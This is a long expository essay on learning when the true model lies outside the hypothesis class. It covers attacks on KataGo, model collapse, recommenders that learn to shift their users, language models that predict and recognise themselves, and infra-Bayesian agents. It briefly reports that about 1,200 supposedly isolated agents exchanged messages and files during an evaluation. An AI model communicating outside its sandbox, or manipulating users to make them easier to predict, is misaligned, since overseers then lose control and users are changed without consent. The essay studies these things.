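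The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The resulting program played at about the level of top professionals, but at 65,536 visits it lost 78 per cent of games to an attacker trained against it.

These results leave some hope for defending Go programs. Defending against any one attack took little computation, and in the nine-round experiment finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if researchers could find varied attacks with less computation. Most of the evidence for the newer attacks consists of win rates, which show misprediction only indirectly. There is also direct evidence for the transformer, which misjudged ring positions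 even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

### The network, the training data or the search?

KataGo's main developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. If so, the right function might be missing from the implicit class, or at least be hard for a convolutional network to learn. The transformer's defeat shows that the weakness doesn't require convolution. The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training.

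Network design still affects how often the ring attack succeeds. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on the same million human games, one purely convolutional and one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both networks played the original ring attacker from 24 openings in which a ring already existed, with 30 games per opening. The convolutional network lost 70 per cent of these games and the mixed network lost 24 per cent. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, so it has passed only the kind of test that KataGo's first defence also passed.

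They also measured how well the networks predicted who would own each point on the board, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error in the ring positions was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. If every point ends up as 1 or −1, a network that always answered 0 would have an error of 1. The mixed network did slightly worse than that, and the convolutional network did much worse because it was confidently wrong.

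Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays itself may never explore positions like these. But the networks in Ju's experiment learned from human games, and one of them still did badly. Perhaps human games rarely include these positions either, since human players, like self-play programs, seldom build large rings and then lose them.

More search helps but doesn't remove the problem, because the search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. A commenter under *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of its experiments, suggested that some of the newer attacks delay the disaster until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. Consistent with this, an attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But other attackers still won about half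 their games at 65,536 visits, so too little search can't be the whole explanation.

The best-supported explanation is that the training games didn't single out a correct rule for rings. KataGo's network could learn to handle any particular version of the attack from examples, so for each version its implicit class contained a function that handled it. The failure therefore looks more like underspecification than misspecification. However, nobody has yet found one setting of the weights that handles every version, so the class may lack a function that does.

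If gaps in self-play are the cause, training against a varied population of opponents should help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of two such methods in a two-player game. Both made agents harder to exploit than training a single player did, but when each agent was frozen and an attacker was trained against it, the attacker eventually won more than half its games.

By contrast, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent trained by self-play, without a population, to play an online strategy game. The agent held first place on the public ranking for two months and beat the strongest human players. This shows that self-play can produce excellent results against ordinary opponents, but it is weak evidence of robustness, since KataGo had been in public use for about three years before Wang's team found its weaknesses.

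### Training on a model's own output

Generative models face a different version of the problem when their output becomes training data for later models. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. They then trained the next model on text generated by the first, and repeated the process. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

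In this case the team measured the misprediction by testing each generation of models on real text. The models were worse at predicting it when they trained only on generated text. When a tenth of the original data remained in each round, accuracy fell only slightly.

Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error. Each generation learns from only a finite sample, its training may be imperfect, and its hypothesis class may not contain the target distribution. The last is non-realizability, which can do damage in a single generation. For example, if a model that can represent only a single bell curve trains on data with two separate peaks, its output will not have those two peaks.

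But collapse can happen even when the model class contains the true distribution. Suppose each generation fits a normal distribution to 101 numbers drawn from the previous generation's fit. Every generation's data then come from a distribution in the class. But a finite sample tends to miss rare values, and once the fitted curve has narrowed, later generations have no original data to correct it. The logarithm of the variance falls by about 0.01 per generation on average, so after 1,000 generations the variance is typically about a twenty-thousandth of its original value. Shumailov's team proved that in this setting the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

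Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that these experiments discard most or all of the old data in each round, whereas in practice people usually add new data to what they already have. They compared the two policies mathematically for linear regression. Let d be the number of weights, T the number of examples added in each round, and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels. After n rounds of fitting, the extra squared error on real data is

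$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n\ \text{ if new data replace old}, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\ \text{ if data accumulate}.$$

With 100 weights and 1,101 examples per round, the first factor is 0.1σ². After 20 rounds, the error is 2σ² if the data are replaced and about 0.16σ² if they accumulate. If they accumulate, the error never exceeds 0.165σ², however many rounds follow. This is because the new examples in round i make up 1/i of the accumulated data, so their noise shifts the fit about 1/i as far and adds about 1/i² as much to the squared error.

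They found the same contrast in small language models trained on simple stories. The loss on test stories rose from round to round when generated stories replaced the old ones, but not when the old ones stayed in the training set. This is good evidence that collapse can be avoided without enlarging the model class. But keeping the old data assumes that developers can keep growing the training set. After 20 rounds the original data are only a twentieth of the total, so a developer limited to a fixed-size sample would train on less and less of them.

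### Learners that gain by changing their inputs

A learner can also do better on its objective by changing the data it later receives. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In their simplest test, cooperating lowers an agent's current reward but raises its next reward by more. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should always defect.

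The result changed when they added population-based training, a common way to tune learning settings, and agents often learned to cooperate. In this method, several learners train in parallel, and slightly changed copies of the most successful ones periodically replace the least successful. Suppose that defecting adds 1 point now, while cooperating adds 2 points to the next step. Over ten steps, a learner that always defects earns 10 points and one that always cooperates earns 18. Each learner's own updates still favour defecting, but learners are selected by their totals, which favours cooperators.

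The mechanism that produced cooperation could also lead a recommendation system to change its users. Krueger and colleagues simulated a site that predicts which articles people will click on. In the simulation, the articles people saw affected both their interests and whether they returned. Population-based training made the system change its users more. Moving learners between environments during training reduced the effect in the simpler test, because one learner's influence then benefited another learner.

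These experiments had no harmful misprediction to measure. A recommendation system can become more accurate by changing its audience, like the forecaster who gains by making a coin more biased. A larger hypothesis class wouldn't remove the incentive to do this, and a system with a better model of its own influence might change its audience more effectively.

### Language models that predict themselves

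An agent that shares its world with copies of itself would benefit from knowing how it tends to behave. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models have this knowledge by asking them how they would respond to hypothetical prompts, for example what the second character of their answer would be if they had to continue a given phrase. They fine-tuned one model to predict its own answers and a second model to predict the first model's answers, using the same records of the first model's behaviour.

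The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. Llama-3-70B was right about its own behaviour 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model overall, was right about Llama's behaviour 31.8 per cent of the time. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions about itself largely changed to match. But the advantage appeared only on simple questions, not on harder tasks such as predicting properties of a longer piece of writing.

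These are direct measurements of misprediction, and Llama was wrong about itself more than half the time. They don't suggest that the right function was missing, because a network with the same weights gives the true answer whenever someone actually enters the hypothetical prompt. The difficulty is getting that answer in a single pass through the network while responding to a different question.

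Other researchers have found less self-knowledge. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared their answers with the probabilities they gave to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The two results may be compatible, because only Binder's models had been trained for the task.

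Evidence on whether models recognize their own writing is also mixed. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those of people and other models with 73.5 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. After training on 500 examples, two weaker models exceeded 90 per cent. But in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson and colleagues had models write questions meant to reveal which answers were their own, and found that the models could not consistently pick them out. The models tended to choose the answer that seemed best, regardless of who wrote it.

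Telling a model that its partner is a copy of itself can change how it acts, even if it couldn't recognize a copy unaided. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Long and Teplica had models play a repeated game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared fund. Some models were told in the prompt that the other players were copies of themselves, while others were told only that they were AI agents. This changed how much they contributed, but whether they contributed more or less depended on the rest of the prompt. The experiment measured contributions, so it can't show whether the models predicted their copies correctly.

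Copies of an agent can also interact when nobody intended them to. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. This shows that a real environment can contain many copies of an agent, but not that a missing hypothesis caused their behavior.

### Working out what a partner will do

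Meulemans and colleagues observe that the most impressive results in multi-agent reinforcement learning come from purely competitive or purely cooperative games. Most dealings between people mix competition and cooperation, as do many of the games researchers have given to language models.

In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which two players do best by choosing the same option but prefer different ones. Its partner alternated between the two options, but GPT-4 kept choosing the one it preferred. If a match pays 10 points on a player's preferred option and 7 on the other, and a mismatch pays nothing, always choosing the preferred option earns an average of 5 points per round against this partner, while following the partner's pattern would earn 8.5.

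When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it got the pattern right after a few rounds. But it didn't use such predictions to choose its own moves unless the prompt made it produce one first, in which case it coordinated much better. Its poorer coordination without that prompt therefore wasn't caused by an inability to predict its partner.

Researchers later trained agents to adapt to their opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that reads the history of many hands against the same opponent. The agent trained against a selection of strong earlier versions of itself, and researchers tested it on two very small forms of poker. It won substantially more from opponents with built-in flaws and remained competitive against opponents playing a Nash equilibrium. Those gains suggest it had learned something about each opponent, though winnings are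 only indirect evidence of better predictions.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-Agent Cooperation through In-Context Co-Player Inference*. They trained sequence models against varied partners, and the models learned to adjust to each partner within a single episode. This made them vulnerable to extortion, because a partner could profit by rewarding and punishing them. When two such agents trained together, each pressured the other in this way, and they ended up cooperating.

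This result is encouraging for agents that can't compute a perfect model of their equals, since the cooperating agents had no reflective oracle or access to each other's code. But their ability to adapt came from a training mix that the researchers chose. KataGo also did very well against every kind of opponent it had trained on. A harder test would be to freeze these agents, train a new partner to exploit them, and record the agents' payoffs and how they predict the partner's moves.

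## Do methods designed for a missing truth do better?

If non-realizability causes harm in practice, an agent designed to handle it should beat an ordinary one on some task that matters. Infra-Bayesianism attempts to design such an agent from first principles. Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, but the first working program came only in 2026. Deep-learning developers have simpler remedies, such as training in varied simulations, training against attackers and combining several networks.

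### Beliefs that leave part of the world open

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, including things the agent knows nothing about. Bad guesses about those things can prevent the agent from learning what it otherwise could. Suppose an agent watches two coins flipped in turn, where the first lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the second is fair. The agent has two hypotheses, that both coins land heads 90 per cent of the time or that both are fair. The first hypothesis is right about the first coin, but it predicts the second so badly that it loses on average about 0.14 nats more per pair of flips than the second hypothesis. After 100 pairs, the odds are typically over a million to one in favour of two fair coins. The agent then gives heads on the first coin a probability of about 50 per cent, when the correct figure is 90.

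Kosoy describes this kind of failure in an interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). Her remedy is to let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. For example, a hypothesis could set the first coin's chance of heads at 90 per cent and place no constraint on the second. The agent works out each action's expected reward under every distribution in the set, then takes the action whose lowest expected reward is highest. If the true environment is anywhere in the set, the agent can expect at least that much reward. Averaging over the set would lose this guarantee, because the average is a single distribution, which the second coin may not match.

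Some Bayesian methods avoid this failure. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, cites a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that if every second bit of a sequence is 1, Solomonoff's mixture learns to predict those bits whatever pattern the others follow, even an uncomputable one. Whether it also learns to predict those bits when they are only usually 1 was an open question.

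*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet to show what sets can add. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. A predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask, and the other player may bet on the answer or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his choice of answer does not affect the truth, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega foresees both his answers and the correct ones, and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round.

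Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also gives each answer an even chance, but her set of distributions includes every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever she plans to answer, some distribution in the set has Omega picking the question she gets wrong. Betting therefore has a negative worst case and refusing has a worst case of zero, so she refuses.

An ordinary learner that only tracked its average winnings would also stop betting after some losses. Matolcsi proves that a simple rule achieves an infra-Bayesian guarantee whenever the agent faces the same few choices each round and a fixed set of distributions limits what can follow each choice. The agent takes the action with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. This rule doesn't use sets, so an agent can get the guarantee without infra-Bayesian beliefs. The beliefs should matter more when there are too many actions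 to try each one.

### What the guarantees require

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) turns the idea into a learning problem. Each round, the agent chooses an option and an adversary chooses the distribution of outcomes from a set attached to that option. The agent doesn't know these sets, but it has a class of hypotheses about them that includes the true one. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the most it could have guaranteed if it had known the true sets but not the adversary's choices.

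The class therefore still has to contain a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis can be partial. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how the robot moves and how the objects it handles behave, but its hypotheses about people only set limits on what they may do. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once. An agent with low regret does about as well as the best guarantee that any of the true ones provides, so a vague true hypothesis doesn't hold it back if the class also contains a more useful one that is true.

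*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) shows how an agent can learn the sets. The learner starts with a narrow range of outcomes that it assumes the adversary can cause, and widens the range when the average outcome falls outside it. It therefore never has to learn about harm that the adversary could do but doesn't. Suppose one option has yielded about 0.8 points a round, and another always yields 0.6. The learner treats 0.8 as the first option's worst case and keeps choosing that option. If the average over a block of rounds drops to 0.5, the learner widens the range, lowers the option's value to 0.5 and switches to the other.

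They prove that a learner of this general kind can run in polynomial time when linear equations connect each option to its possible average outcomes. Its total regret then grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round is about ten times smaller after a million rounds than after 10,000. But several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard.

For agents whose actions lead from one state to another, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of roughly H√(S³AT), where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. With 100 states and four actions, the bound is uninformative for at least the first four million episodes. The agent might learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and a language-model agent faces far more than 100 states.

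### The trap bandit

The first implementation, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), handles much smaller problems. In its main experiment, one slot machine gives a point 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the machine that gives points more often also has a small chance of taking away 1,000 points.

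The Bayesian agents begin with some probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and prepares for whichever kind of world is worse. It does use ordinary probabilities for which machine pays more. Regret in these results is the expected shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
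|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The figures fit runs of 100 pulls, with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped machine. That machine is then worth 0.7 points per pull in a safe world and −9.3 in a risky one, while the other is worth 0.3 in both. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, −9.3 and 0.3, and chooses the machine worth 0.3. In a safe world, it loses 0.4 points per pull by doing this, or about 40 over the run. It doesn't discover the mistake because it avoids the only machine whose results could show that the world is safe.

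A Bayesian who knew which machine paid more would make the same choice at any probability of risk above 4 per cent, since 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. The agent that did badly started at 1 per cent. The experiment shows how much reward a bad prior can lose when one mistake carries a very large penalty, but both agents had the true world among their hypotheses. A single catastrophe would have convinced the Bayesian that the world was risky, because catastrophes can't happen in a safe one.

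To test how the agents do when the truth is missing, the researchers would have to leave the trap out of both sets of hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent that considered only safe worlds would pull the better-paying machine, just as the Bayesian does. The infra-Bayesian agent in the experiment was cautious because the researchers knew about the trap and included it in the agent's hypotheses.

In another experiment, the agents know only that the first machine pays out between 30 and 70 per cent of the time and the second between 40 and 80, and that the odds may change before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second, which guarantees 0.4 points per pull. The Bayesians in the comparison are certain of one extreme combination of odds. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine.

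If the first machine kept paying 70 per cent of the time and the second 40, the infra-Bayesian agent would never switch to the first. It would lose an average of 0.3 points per pull, so its regret would grow in proportion to the number of pulls. The paper defends this on the ground that an adversary might be using the first machine as bait. That is a good reason for caution against a real adversary, but when the first machine is simply better, the agent gives up a lot of reward by avoiding it.

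The agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is more than 55 per cent accurate, whereas Bell and colleagues' value-based learners can end up with the worst policy. But the agent received a full description of the game, including the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. All these problems have few outcomes and hypotheses, and they are stateless, meaning an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. The paper leaves neural networks and larger hypothesis classes to future work.

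### How detailed must a partial hypothesis be?

Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy and concluded that its provable guarantees are still "pretty weak". He begins with an ordinary learner that assumes the odds of each observation depend only on its latest action. A proof that the learner has low regret when this assumption holds doesn't rule out a policy that does badly when it fails. For example, a policy could take the worse of two actions as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and take the better one forever after the pattern breaks. If the observations are fair coin flips, it takes the worse action only twice on average, so its regret is tiny. If they do alternate, it takes the worse action every time.

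He concedes that the example feels contrived and that real training might not produce such a policy. But KataGo had a flaw of this kind. It failed to recognize large rings of stones, and this barely affected its results in self-play.

Sets of distributions help with this problem only if they are specific enough. Suppose the agent loses 3 points for a bad observation and 1 for the worse action. An adversary with full control of the observations can make them all bad, so that the agent loses 3 points per round. If the adversary instead alternates good and bad observations to trigger the flaw, the agent loses an average of 1.5 points per round from the observations and 1 from the action, or 2.5 in total. The flaw therefore doesn't make the worst case worse, and an agent can have low regret and still have the flaw.

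The result changes if the class also contains the hypothesis that every second observation must be good. An adversary bound by that rule can take only 1.5 points per round through the observations but 2.5 by triggering the flaw, so a policy with low regret can't have the flaw. This improves on the classical theory, because the hypothesis leaves the other half of the observations unspecified. But the agent needs a hypothesis that accounts for most of the good things that happen to it.

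Matolcsi illustrates the difficulty with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and expects the worst from everything else. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. Even an adversary trying to trick it into touching the stove would not give it such good luck, so none of its hypotheses explains what happened, and the guarantee no longer ensures that it will avoid the stove. One proposed solution is to add hypotheses that limit the average harm from everything the agent doesn't model. But the average must be taken over some period, and a world with ever longer runs of good and bad luck, like the coin whose runs double in length, would break a limit over any fixed period. He suspects that a useful hypothesis class would need very detailed hypotheses, and he doubts that theory can establish whether they would fit inside a realistic agent.

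In replies under the post, a commenter who appears to be Kosoy disputes the stove example. The commenter argues that any learner has to explore, and that people who experimented with chemicals may also have looked foolish before they discovered fertilizers and medicines. A natural algorithm with low regret would repeatedly pick a plausible hypothesis and follow the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if the best policy for some plausible hypothesis included doing so. This is a fair defence of the algorithm, but the theory was meant to prove that agents behave well. The commenter also looks for a stronger requirement that would rule out touching the stove, but withdraws the first version because it is inconsistent.

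According to the replies on the question of detail, a prior can probably be both rich and feasible to compute with, since deep learning already shows that simple algorithms can do well in many domains. That success is some evidence that such priors exist, but it is also evidence that ordinary training can get far without sets of distributions.

### What the usual remedies assume

Training in varied simulations works if the real world resembles something in their range. Appel and Kosoy point out that robust reinforcement learning usually makes a similar assumption. In the typical method, the agent trains in one simulation and prepares for every environment within a certain distance of it. The simulation must be accurate enough for the real world to fall within that distance, and it must be realizable for the agent. They also note that realistic approximations often work in some regions and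 fail in others, which a single measure of distance describes poorly.

Varied training has worked well when developers knew what to vary, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun or, in 2026, the partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. More variety of the wrong kind doesn't help, as with the small transformers trained only on linear functions.

Adversarial training is closer to infra-Bayesianism, because it also prepares the agent for the worst member of a set. The set is whatever attacks a second network can find, so the designers don't have to specify it, but the defence is limited by how well that network searches. New attackers still won many games against the defended Go programs and, in 2026, against agents trained with a population of opponents.

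The networks in an ensemble can serve as a rough set of hypotheses that nobody has to specify. Suppose five networks estimate the reward of a risky action as 6, 7, 7, 8 and 2, and all five estimate the reward of a safe action as 4. An agent that averages the estimates takes the risky action, which has a mean of 6, while one that uses the lowest estimate takes the safe action. Using the lowest estimate helps if the risky action really is dangerous and at least one network rates it below the safe one. But networks with the same design and training data often share weaknesses, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did on pixelated images. If all five networks had given the risky action a 7, the lowest estimate would also have been 7, and both agents would have taken it.
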